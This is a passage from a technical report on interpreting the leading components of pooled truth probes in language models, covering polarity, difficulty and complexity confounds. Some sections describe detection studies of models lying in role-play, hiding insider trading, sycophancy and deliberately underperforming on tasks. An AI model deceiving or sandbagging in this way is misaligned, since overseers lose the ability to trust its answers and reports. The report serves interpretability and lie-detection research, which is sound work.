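and recorded how much it changed. The 14 domain-specific directions increased it by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction decreased it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case and 7% less likely in the second. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and minimal when it initially favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore made the model more or less confident but did not reliably correct its mistakes.

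Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, which would make it useful for detecting falsehoods but not for changing what the model does. The experiment is consistent with this idea but gives it only weak support. SimpleQA tests only factual knowledge, so the many specific directions that came from factual datasets had an advantage over a general direction that also had to cover sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. All of the directions were also probe weights, which can be a poor substitute for the difference in class means when steering, so it is unclear whether a general direction built from class means would also have failed.

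## Working out what each component represents

SVD returns each component as a list of several thousand numbers, along with its share of the probes' total squared length and one loading per probe. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the leading component represents truth, some feature of the wording, or question difficulty. Researchers need labelled texts to find out and, ideally, texts written for the purpose.

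### From loadings to a tested reading

The loadings are a natural place to start because they sort the tasks. If trivia probes load positively on a component and arithmetic probes load negatively, the component has something to do with the difference between trivia and arithmetic. But tasks differ in many ways at once, so an irrelevant property can fit the loadings by chance. If five of ten tasks load positively and five negatively, an irrelevant property that also divides them five and five will match the loadings on at least eight tasks about 21% of the time. This counts matches in either direction, since a component's sign is arbitrary. Someone who considers a dozen such properties should expect two or three to fit this well.

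Another useful check is whether a component belongs to a single task. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* pooled true-minus-false activation differences from eight categories of fact in a Qwen model. The leading direction was meant to apply to all eight, but it had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction for just one of them, which continent a place is in.

The next step is to project texts that none of the probes trained on. With $w_j$ the component converted back to ordinary activation coordinates, a text's score is

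$$s_j(h)=w_j\cdot h.$$

The AUROC of these scores should be computed separately for each task, because an average can hide a reversal. A component with an AUROC of 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest has the same average as one at chance on every task, yet it carries a lot of information about truth. Projection shows on which tasks a component separates true from false, but not what the component detects on those tasks.

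Reading the texts that score highest and lowest on a component suggests what it may represent. It helps to include texts from the middle of the range and hide the labels, since a reader who expects to see truth will probably see it. The extremes are a small and unusual sample, so any description based on them is only a hypothesis. A fair test is to give the description to someone else and ask them to predict which of two new texts will score higher.

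One can then label the texts for every property under suspicion and fit a regression. For truth and polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), it would be

$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\tau+\beta_2p+\beta_3\,\tau p+\text{error},$$

where $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false statements, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated ones. Length, topic and difficulty can go in as further terms. The product $\tau p$ is easy to forget and can matter most. Suppose that a component's score is exactly $\tau p$, and that the data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of statement. The score's correlation with truth is zero, and so is its correlation with polarity, although the two together determine it completely. A regression still can't account for properties that nobody labelled, or separate ones that always occur together.

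Texts that vary one property at a time can separate the properties a component might represent, though clean edits are hard to make. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's truth as well as its polarity, so a test of polarity needs true and false statements in both affirmative and negated form. Swapping one word can change the final token as well as the truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compares pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and reads the activation at the full stop so that both sentences end in the same token. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer word, and the leading direction turned by more than 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.474).

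Such data are the best evidence of what a component responds to, but they don't show that the model uses the component. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, probes on the larger Qwen models distinguished almost perfectly between prompts for an explanation suited to a PhD researcher and prompts for one suited to a five-year-old. But adding the probe's direction to the activations barely changed how technical the answers were.

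### Perpendicular components and overlapping concepts

SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whereas the concepts behind them can lie at any angle. Let half of the probes have the weight vector $a$ and the other half $b$, both of length 1, with cosine $c$ between them. The two components then lie along $a+b$ and $a-b$, and their shares of the squared length are

$$\frac{1+c}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

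If $a$ and $b$ are 60 degrees apart, the leading component lies along their sum, 30 degrees from each, and holds 75%. The second component lies along their difference and holds the remaining 25%. Neither component is $a$ or $b$, so it would be a mistake to name one after each. The sum and difference of two vectors of equal length are always perpendicular, so the right angle between the components doesn't show that the model represents two concepts separately.

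Components with similar shares are also unstable. In a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found roughly perpendicular truth axes for plain and negated city sentences, which corresponds to $c$ near zero and shares near 50%. Suppose the cosine $c$ is 0.05. With five affirmative and five negated probes, the leading component lies exactly along the sum of the affirmative and negated directions. With six affirmative and four negated probes, it is 38 degrees away from that sum and within 6 degrees of the affirmative direction. Replacing one negated dataset with an affirmative one would therefore be enough to change the component's interpretation. At a cosine of 0.5, the same replacement would turn the component by only about 10 degrees.

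For this reason, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports the relative gap between the two largest eigenvalues,

$$\gamma=\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{\lambda_1},$$

which is about 0.1 for the nearly perpendicular probes and 0.67 for those with a cosine of 0.5. The paper computed it from the cosines among the truth directions of 33 categories of fact. Averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across 14 models, so the leading component there was in little danger of rotating into the second.

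When the gap is small, it is safer to interpret the plane that contains both components than to interpret each component separately. Replacing a negated probe with an affirmative one rotates the components within the plane through $a$ and $b$ but doesn't change the plane itself. If the rows of $V$ and $V'$ are the pairs of components from two sets of tasks, the singular values of $VV'^{\top}$ are the cosines of the angles between the two planes, so the planes nearly coincide when both values are close to 1. One can then use labelled texts to find the direction within the plane that best separates true from false.

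If the aim is only to control a model, the components don't need to be interpreted individually. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on the differences between activations from sycophantic and honest prompts and kept 100 or 150 components as one subspace. They multiplied the part of each activation inside the subspace by $\beta^2$ and the rest by $\beta$. Flipping or rotating components within the subspace doesn't change this operation. Raising $\beta$ made three models answer more honestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between $\beta$ and the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show which components mattered. As with any centred PCA, the subspace describes only how the differences vary around their average.

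### Polarity in LLaMA3-8B

Polarity is the best-studied case of a component that is related to truth without being a truth detector. *Truth is Universal* approximates the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat h_{ij}=\mu_i+\tau_{ij}\,t_G+\tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean activation, $t_G$ the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-dependent one. Relative to the mean of its dataset, each kind of statement has the following position.

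| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | $t_G+t_P$ | $t_G-t_P$ |
| False | $-t_G-t_P$ | $-t_G+t_P$ |

Only $t_G$ points from false to true in both columns. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G+t_P$, which is why it can fail on negated statements.

The paper applied PCA to the activations after the centring and averaging described earlier. Because the negated statements form separate datasets, the centring removes any constant effect of the word "not" along with the topic. The first two components, which nearly coincide with $t_G$ and $t_P$, explain more than 60% of the variance that remains after these steps, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. The 60% figure therefore describes how truth-related differences are arranged, and most of the variation among raw activations lies in other directions.

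Results on held-out topics support this interpretation. Both directions were estimated with one topic left out, then used to score the affirmative and negated statements about that topic. The AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both kinds of statement. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Results were similar for five other models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

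It is less clear what $t_P$ represents. The product $\tau p$ equals $+1$ whenever a statement would be true with the "not" deleted, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get $+1$. The direction could therefore represent only an association between Paris and France, the kind of association Marks and Tegmark suspected their probes of using. In a set of plain and negated statements, a label for this association is identical to truth multiplied by polarity, so correlations cannot distinguish the two.

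True and false comparisons of numbers, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. *Truth is Universal* infers that the model does not always classify a statement as affirmative or negated, and therefore describes the plane by $t_G$ and $t_P$ instead of by one direction for each polarity. But the same result would be expected if $t_P$ recorded association, since fifty-one is not closely associated with any particular number. A better test would use false affirmative statements about closely associated things, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". These should score high on $t_P$ if it records association and low if it records truth.

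The two directions don't capture all of the shared structure, even though there was no noticeable third component. With both removed from the activations, a probe trained on plain and negated sentences about cities no longer worked on other topics. Adding statements joined by "and" to the training data restored transfer to "and" and "or" statements about other topics.

The paper also tested a classifier built from $t_G$ on lies that the model told in role-play, for instance as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The classifier included a separate direction that detects polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need different thresholds. It correctly classified 94% of 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths. However, nearly all the lies came from scenarios with an incentive to lie, so a classifier that detected incentives rather than lies would also have done well. Honest answers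 given despite an incentive can distinguish the two, but there were only six. The classifier got 82% of them right on average over repeated training runs, which is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to rule out that it was detecting incentives.

### When general truth is not the leading component

In LLaMA3-8B, the first component represented general truth and the second represented the polarity-dependent direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found the opposite order in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper wrote each fact in four forms (true and false, affirmative and negated) and subtracted the activations for each false statement from those for the true statement of the same polarity, so that a signal for "not" cancels. It then ran SVD on the differences from affirmative and negated pairs together, without labels for polarity.

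At layer 15, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. The paper describes this as recovering the polarity direction without polarity labels, where "polarity" means $t_P$, the direction along which negation reverses the order of true and false statements. Used as a truth detector, the leading direction would rank affirmative statements correctly and negated ones backwards. A probe trained on affirmative statements behaved similarly, with an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

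The formula for two groups of vectors explains why $t_P$ comes before $t_G$. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415, measured one layer earlier. If both groups had the same number of vectors, all of equal length, their difference, $t_P$, would hold 71% of the squared length and their sum, $t_G$, would hold 29%. A positive cosine would put $t_G$ first, as in LLaMA3-8B. The order therefore depends on how the model treats negation, and it can change from one layer to the next.

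The same reversal would occur with probe weights. If half of the rows come from affirmative datasets and half from negated ones, and the two groups have negative cosines with each other, SVD will return $t_P$ first. Opposite-signed loadings for the two groups are a warning that this has happened. Averaging the rows avoids the problem because $t_P$ cancels and $t_G$ remains. Restricting the data to one polarity also avoids it, but the resulting direction fails on the other polarity. On affirmative pairs of well-known facts, the leading SVD direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B detected truth well, with an AUROC of 0.938.

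### A doubtful label for a dominant component

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* shows how easy it is to give a component a plausible name. The study took the difference between the mean activations under two framings for each of six prompt properties, then ran PCA on the six differences. The paper interprets the dominant first component as a sign that someone had modified the prompt.

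This reading has a problem, because both framings modify the prompt. For evaluation awareness, one version adds "Your answer will be scored for correctness" to the question, and the other adds "A friend is asking you this casually". Both activations would contain a signal for modification, so subtracting one from the other would mostly cancel it. Something else would have to produce the component, possibly just one difference being longer than the rest. If six differences were perpendicular and one was four times as long as the others, the first PCA component would hold about 77% of the variance without representing anything common to all six.

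Projecting unmodified questions onto the component would test the paper's interpretation directly. If the component detects modification, questions with either framing should lie on one side and unmodified questions on the other.

The study compared the weight vectors of its trained probes without decomposing them. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the study takes this as evidence of six independent internal states, but low cosines are not enough to show independence. Each probe came from the layer where it was most accurate, so some of the comparisons are between different layers. In one Qwen model, most probes came from layers 4 to 6, but the one for the intended audience came from layer 18. In Llama-4-Scout, the audience probe was only 43% accurate, worse than guessing, and its weights were still nearly perpendicular to all the others. Low cosines therefore can't distinguish a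 probe that detects a separate concept from one that detects nothing.

The paper's probes also averaged 81% accuracy in the Qwen models on questions from a new benchmark, but the framing sentences were the same as in training. A probe that recognised those sentences would have transferred just as well, so the test would need reworded framings to support the more general interpretation.

### Having a language model read the extremes

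Reading examples by hand becomes tedious with a hundred components. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had a language model read them instead and used its judgements to choose components. They collected layer 15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over each reply, from role-play scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. Dropping ambiguous replies left 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones. They then standardised the activations, ran PCA and kept the top 100 components.

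For each component, GPT-5-mini received the eight examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. It had to describe both groups, say how they differed, and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other settings. It was told to give low ratings to components that seemed to track wording specific to the task. No component received more than 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice, kept the 19 components that received a 6 both times, and trained a probe on the role-play data using only those components.

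They tested it on replies from very different situations. In one, a model acting as a trader had to decide whether to admit using insider information. In another, the model was told to underperform deliberately on some tasks. The table gives the AUROC for each situation and the results of a search that chose components using labels from the test situation.

| Probe | Insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
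|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test situation, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For insider trading, the judge's selection closed 78% of the gap between the full-activation probe and the label-guided search. For underperformance, it closed 25%. A third test, in which the model had to confirm an earlier lie about insider trading, was not very informative because the full-activation probe already scored 0.874.

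The search results show that the components a probe relies on most are not necessarily the ones that generalise. When Yoo and Skapars selected the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe, transfer was no better than with the full activations. They also tried the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the underperformance data. A probe retrained on the role-play data with those components did even worse, scoring below chance on the underperformance data. Explained variance was also a poor guide, as the 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the judge's 19 on both situations in the table.

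It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the judge's understanding of the components. Using 19 directions instead of 4,096 activation entries reduces overfitting by itself, especially with only 231 examples. The remaining 81 components did worse than the chosen 19, which suggests that the choice mattered, but a comparison with many random sets of 19 would measure this better. The individual descriptions also had mixed success. The label-guided search picked five components for more than one test situation, and the judge had given three of them its top rating. One of those three contrasts denying or deflecting with providing details, which sounds like a feature of deception in many settings. But another of the five was rated only 3 because the judge found only vocabulary about medical leave and project status in it. Either the judge missed something, or the search picked the component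 because of a coincidence in the test data.

The method would also suit components of probe weights, with each component scoring a set of held-out texts for the judge to read. Truth is harder to recognize than denial or deflection, which are visible in a reply, because nothing in the wording of "Indium has the symbol As" shows that it is false. A judge that doesn't know the chemistry will tend to describe the topic or style of the extreme examples, and could dismiss a good truth direction as a surface cue. Providing the correct answer alongside every example would reduce that risk, but would also make the judge more likely to report a truth direction where there is none. The judge's description, like a human's, would then need testing on new texts.

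## How question difficulty gets into the leading component

A leading component may correlate with question difficulty, so that hard questions score low on it or probes for hard tasks have small loadings. This can happen for three reasons. All the probes may have learned to detect easy questions, because a model mostly answers those correctly. Truth may lie along a different direction in tasks that need more steps. Or the component may represent truth in every task, and the probes for hard tasks may estimate it less accurately. A correlation between loadings and difficulty therefore doesn't prove that the component represents difficulty instead of truth.

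Difficulty also differs from complexity, which is the number of retrieval or reasoning steps a question needs. A question about an obscure birth year is difficult but not complex. No published study appears to interpret the leading component of pooled truth probes as either difficulty or complexity, so the evidence is indirect.

### Easy questions as a shortcut

A constructed example shows how far difficulty can pull a probe away from truth. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for an incorrect one, with equal numbers of both, and let $E$ be the question's difficulty, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The activation is

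$$h=y\,t-3E\,q+\varepsilon,$$

where $t$ is the truth direction, $q$ is a perpendicular direction along which easy questions score higher, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1 in every direction. The correlation between $y$ and $E$ is −0.5, so the average difficulty is −0.5 for correct answers and 0.5 for incorrect ones. The difference in means is then

$$\mu^+-\mu^-=2t-3(-0.5-0.5)\,q=2t+3q,$$

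which is proportional to $t+1.5q$ and has a cosine of only 0.55 with truth. LDA does much better. Within each class the variance is 1 along $t$ and $9\times0.75+1=7.75$ along $q$, and dividing by these variances gives $t+0.19q$, with a cosine of 0.98.

The table gives AUROCs for this example, assuming normal distributions within each class. The last column compares correct and incorrect answers only when the questions are equally difficult.

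| Direction | Cosine with truth | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| LDA | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Truth alone ($t$) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Easiness alone ($q$) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

LDA has a higher AUROC than the truth direction because a little information about difficulty improves the prediction. Choosing probes by AUROC therefore favours those that contain some information about difficulty. LDA's advantage also depends on a strong truth signal. If truth moved the activations only a quarter as far, LDA's cosine with the truth direction would fall to 0.79, and the cosine for the difference in means would fall to 0.16.

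Averaging over more tasks preserves this shared shortcut, and the problem is worse if the tasks have no common truth direction. If ten tasks like the one above have mutually perpendicular truth directions but share the same $q$, their difference-in-means probes have cosines of 0.69 with one another, and each probe reaches an AUROC of 0.77 on the other tasks. The leading SVD component holds 72% of the probes' squared length and has a cosine of 0.98 with easiness. It would look like a shared truth direction by every measure so far. With LDA probes, the leading component would hold only 13%, hardly more than the 10% expected from ten perpendicular vectors, but it would still have a cosine of 0.52 with easiness.

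These effects depend on the correlation between the label and difficulty. When statement-truth labels are balanced at every level of difficulty, that correlation is zero and both recipes return $t$. Having equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers overall is not enough, since the example already has them.

### Predicting correctness before there is an answer

Probes can predict correctness labels from the question alone, which is the clearest sign that a probe can fit these labels by tracking something other than truth. *No Answer Needed* recorded activations at the question's last token, before the model had generated anything. The probe was the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those for questions it got wrong. The study covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All the questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses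 were rare, and each model gave one answer per question without random sampling.

The researchers trained on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. This classifier did not use the activations of the model under study. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

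| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier predicted correctness better than the activations did for five of the six models. A classifier can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.8 for answer correctness without access to the answer or the model. The activations did better on most of the other datasets, which suggests that they contain some information about the model's own knowledge. However, the text classifier did better on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, and on arithmetic, the stated confidence of the largest model,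 Llama 3.3 70B, predicted its success better (0.91) than the probe did (0.84).

The probe seems to detect something much like familiarity. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith scored lowest. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" scored lower on average than those it answered incorrectly. The paper suggests that the direction may represent confidence. A model may also have retrieved an answer by the end of a short question, so the probe could be detecting how strongly the model favoured that answer, which would still not show whether the answer is true.

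The near-chance results on GSM8K suggest that what makes a question easy differs between tasks. The difficulty of a birth-year question depends on how well known the person is, while that of a word problem depends on its steps. Classifiers trained on GSM8K itself were 65–67% accurate, compared with about 50% for those trained on trivia, so some of the information was present. The choice of layer may account for some of the failure. The researchers had used trivia to choose layer 76 for Llama 3.3 70B, but at layer 32 the trivia direction's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.63 instead of 0.50. The higher figure is optimistic because it comes from picking the best layer on the test data.

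They also trained a separate direction on each dataset. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal, except those for cities and notable people, which were also closer to the trivia direction. This counts against the extreme version of the constructed example, in which every task shares one easiness direction and all cosines are about 0.69. More realistically, several factual datasets may share a familiarity direction. If these datasets made up most of the rows, they could together determine the leading SVD component, and probes for word problems would have small loadings on it.

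Difficulty for people is even easier to predict from activations than difficulty for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes to predict both from the same activations, again before the model had generated an answer. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40–0.64 with the model's success rate. For GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, predictions of success became less accurate as reasoning effort increased, perhaps because the outcome then depended more on what the model generated after reading the question. A component that matches human difficulty ratings could therefore predict rather poorly which questions the model gets wrong.

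### How much of a correctness score can be difficulty

The pairs of correct and incorrect answers that an AUROC compares may come from the same question or from different ones. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses this to split the score:

$$\text{AUROC}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question, such as its difficulty, is the same for both answers in these pairs, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. Most correctness datasets have one answer per question, so $\lambda$ is zero and even a very high AUROC could come entirely from difficulty.

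To test how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut took 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had generated for 91,573 problems, and predicted whether each was correct from the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem. Although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt, this crude measure of difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for probes of reasoning models. On difficult science questions, with 256 attempts each by a Llama model, it reached 0.917.

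Bulut then rebuilt a published type of probe that reads a model's activations after only four tokens of reasoning. The data were solutions by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 128 competition mathematics problems, again with 256 attempts at each. Across problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849. Only 22 problems had enough correct and incorrect attempts for a comparison within problems, and on those the AUROC dropped to 0.496. It stayed indistinguishable from chance at nine later positions, up to 512 tokens. Nearly all of the probe's apparent success came from recognising the problem. A further analysis found some information about individual attempts, but it was small on average and concentrated in three problems with few failures.

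This is strong evidence about early reasoning in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about ordinary probes of answer correctness, which usually read the end of a finished answer, when the model has had a chance to process what it wrote. A probe that separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question may also be detecting something other than truth. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly, and compared pairs of answers to the same question before either had stated its final result. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the incorrect answer was the first to commit to a result, but only 52% of the time otherwise. The probe seems to have relied on timing, even with difficulty held fixed.

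### Tasks with more steps

Even if labels are balanced at every level of difficulty, tasks of different complexity may have different truth directions. In the most systematic study of this, Poulis and colleagues gave models complete statements and labelled each statement true or false. They built nine tasks in which the number of steps needed to check a statement varies. The last column gives the share of activation variance along each task's own probe direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

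| Task | What the model has to check | Variance along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact, such as which country Paris is in | 17.0% |
| F1 | One negated fact | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| F3 | Whether exactly two of two cities are in a country | 3.3% |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% |
| F5 | How many of six cities are in each of two countries | 1.1% |
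| A1 | A sum with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | A sum with two operations | 0.7% |
| A3 | A sum with three operations | 0.5% |

All the factual tasks use the same knowledge about cities, so the ones with more steps don't require more obscure facts. Poulis and colleagues call the number of steps difficulty, but it is complexity as this report uses the term, because they did not measure how often the models answered wrongly. Statements with more steps are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

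Logistic probes trained at every layer were almost perfect in the early to middle layers for F0 to F3, and as early as layer 4 for F0. F3 looks like a counting task, but a model can solve it by checking two facts separately, and its results followed the pattern of the simpler tasks. Truth became readable at much later layers for F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks. At layer 12, the A1 probe still had an AUROC of only about 0.65. The probe directions for F0 to F3 changed sharply between layers at first, then stabilized in the later half of the model, while those for the harder tasks stabilized less. Using an early layer for all tasks would therefore give strong factual probes but weak arithmetic ones.

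At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts transferred well to F1, F2 and F3, but much worse to F4 and F5. Training on the more complex F3 task didn't solve the problem, as that probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. To find where the difficulty began, the researchers varied the length of the list. A probe's accuracy on its own task dropped once the list had three cities, and fell only slightly further with four or five. In arithmetic, the A1 probe did well on new one-operation sums, but worse on two operations and worse still on three, and the A2 probe stayed below 0.65 on A3. The same limits appeared in a smaller Llama model and two Gemma models.

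Logical complexity alone doesn't always stop a probe from transferring. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on single statements and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored above chance on all topics, though "or" was harder than "and" for three of them. Transfer from plain to negated statements depended on the model. It failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though the paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The level of complexity that prevents transfer may therefore change as models improve, and Poulis and colleagues tested only models with at most 9 billion parameters.

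### How instructions change the comparison

Poulis and colleagues repeated the experiments with instructions in front of the statements. In one version, the model read "Is the following correct?", then the statement, then "Answer:", and the probe used the activation at the final colon. The resulting directions were closely aligned across different wordings of the instructions but had little in common with the directions from bare statements.

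The instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, they raised the A1 probe's average AUROC on F0 to F2 from 0.96 to 1.0. The A2 probe went from weak transfer to 0.96. The A3 probe improved too, except under the "Is the following correct?" prompt, where it barely worked on its own task (0.59). In the Gemma models, the instructions mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simpler factual ones. Transfer to the counting tasks remained poor under every prompt.

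The researchers checked several less interesting explanations. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. A meaningless prefix of the same length, "Green table running bright", also rotated the directions, but by less, and did not improve transfer. With the question "Is the following correct?" but no "Answer" after the statement, the directions were much like those from bare statements. The effect seems to require both a request to judge the statement and a position just before the model's answer.

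If the probes in a matrix were trained on datasets with different prompts, an effect of the prompts can be mistaken for an effect of question complexity. For example, if the arithmetic datasets include an instruction and the factual ones do not, a component that separates them may reflect the instruction rather than the number of steps.

### Is the two-dimensional account tied to one layer?

Poulis and colleagues also dispute the account in *Truth is Universal*, in which a general truth direction $t_G$ and a polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ together describe affirmative and negated statements. They measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained at every layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer used in *Truth is Universal*, both explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was declining.

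They conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions. The measurements at layer 12 are consistent with the original account, so the findings limit its scope more than they refute it. The findings also suggest that SVD would put $t_P$ first at layer 7, as in the small Qwen model, and $t_G$ first at layer 16. If complex tasks go through the same transition at later layers, a single layer could contain mature truth directions for simple tasks and immature ones for complex tasks. The leading component would then depend on complexity even if all the directions eventually converged. The weaker convergence for F4, F5 and arithmetic is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

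### What PCA does when truth directions turn

Another constructed example shows how complexity could become a component. Nine tasks need zero to eight additional steps, and each step turns the truth direction by 10 degrees within one plane, so the simplest and most complex tasks are 80 degrees apart. SVD without centring returns the middle direction, which accounts for 82% of the probes' total squared length. All nine probes load positively on it, from 0.77 at the two extremes to 1 for the middle task. Centred PCA subtracts the mean, which removes most of this shared direction. Its leading component holds 96% of the remaining variance, and its loadings rise steadily from −0.64 for the simplest task to 0.64 for the most complex. This component orders the probes by complexity but is nearly useless for separating true from false across the whole set of tasks.

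SVD can also produce loadings that follow complexity if the tasks are unevenly spread across complexity levels. If seven probes for simple tasks point in one direction and three probes for complex tasks point in another, 60 degrees away, the leading SVD component is 13 degrees from the simple tasks' direction and 47 degrees from the complex tasks' direction. The loadings are then 0.98 for the simple tasks and 0.68 for the complex ones. Each probe detects truth in its own task, and the complex tasks have lower loadings only because the matrix contains more simple tasks.

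The best evidence that the truth direction turns in this way is the F3 probe's failure on F4. If both tasks had the same truth direction and F4 only had a weaker signal, a good estimate from F3 should do about as well on F4 as a probe trained there, but it scores 0.57 against 0.82. However, some of the F4 probe's success may come from a feature specific to that dataset, and F3 has a shortcut that F4 lacks. The arithmetic results suggest more overlap, because a probe for sums with two operations would be unlikely to reach 0.96 on facts about cities if the two truth directions were unrelated. When probes trained on simple tasks fail on complex ones, the cause may be more the weak truth signal in the complex tasks than a difference in direction.

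### Noisy probes for hard tasks

A faint signal lowers a probe's loading even when all the tasks have the same truth direction. Suppose that truth separates the class means by a distance $\delta$ along $t$, and that the activations have variance 1 in each of $d$ directions. A difference in means from $n_+$ true and $n_-$ false items then has a cosine with $t$ of roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2+d\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)}}.$$

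With 100 dimensions and 500 items of each kind, the cosine is 0.95 for an easy task ($\delta=2$, best possible AUROC 0.92) and 0.62 for a hard one ($\delta=0.5$, best possible AUROC 0.64). The loadings on a component that is exactly the truth direction would therefore fall as tasks get harder.

Correctness labels make this worse when a model gets most questions wrong or most questions right, because the probe then has few examples of one class to learn from. One model in *No Answer Needed* answered 10.7% of the GSM8K questions correctly. With 107 correct and 893 incorrect answers, the hard task's cosine would fall from 0.62 to 0.44. If noise from unequal classes is the main cause, both very easy and very hard tasks should have low loadings.

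This could happen in the data of Poulis and colleagues. The share of variance along the probe's direction falls from 29.3% for two joined facts to 0.5% for sums with three operations, and the arithmetic probes had only 700 training examples, compared with 1,116 for F0 to F2. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to the amount of noise, though, as the unstable maze probes of Rodrigues and Kang showed.

Training two probes for the same task on separate samples gives a better guide. If noise alone lowers the task's loading, the loading should be roughly the square root of the cosine between those two probes. In the example, two hard-task probes would have a cosine of 0.38, whose square root is 0.62. A loading well below this would mean that the task's direction differs from the common one. The cosines that Mehrafarin and Konstas report for refitted probes are not quite suitable for this calculation,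 because any two of the five versions shared three-quarters of their training questions. Their difference-in-means directions were far more stable than the probe weights, so noise would lower the loadings of those directions much less.

### The nearest published components

The closest published case is the dominant PCA component with the doubtful label in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. The paper considers whether a single factor, such as prompt difficulty, might underlie all six of its prompt properties, and rejects the idea because the probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular. However, the component came from mean activation differences, not from those weight vectors, so difficulty could still be its source. Some of the prompts, such as those asking for an explanation for a PhD researcher instead of a five-year-old, may well change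 how demanding the task is. But nothing in the results favours difficulty over the other interpretations.

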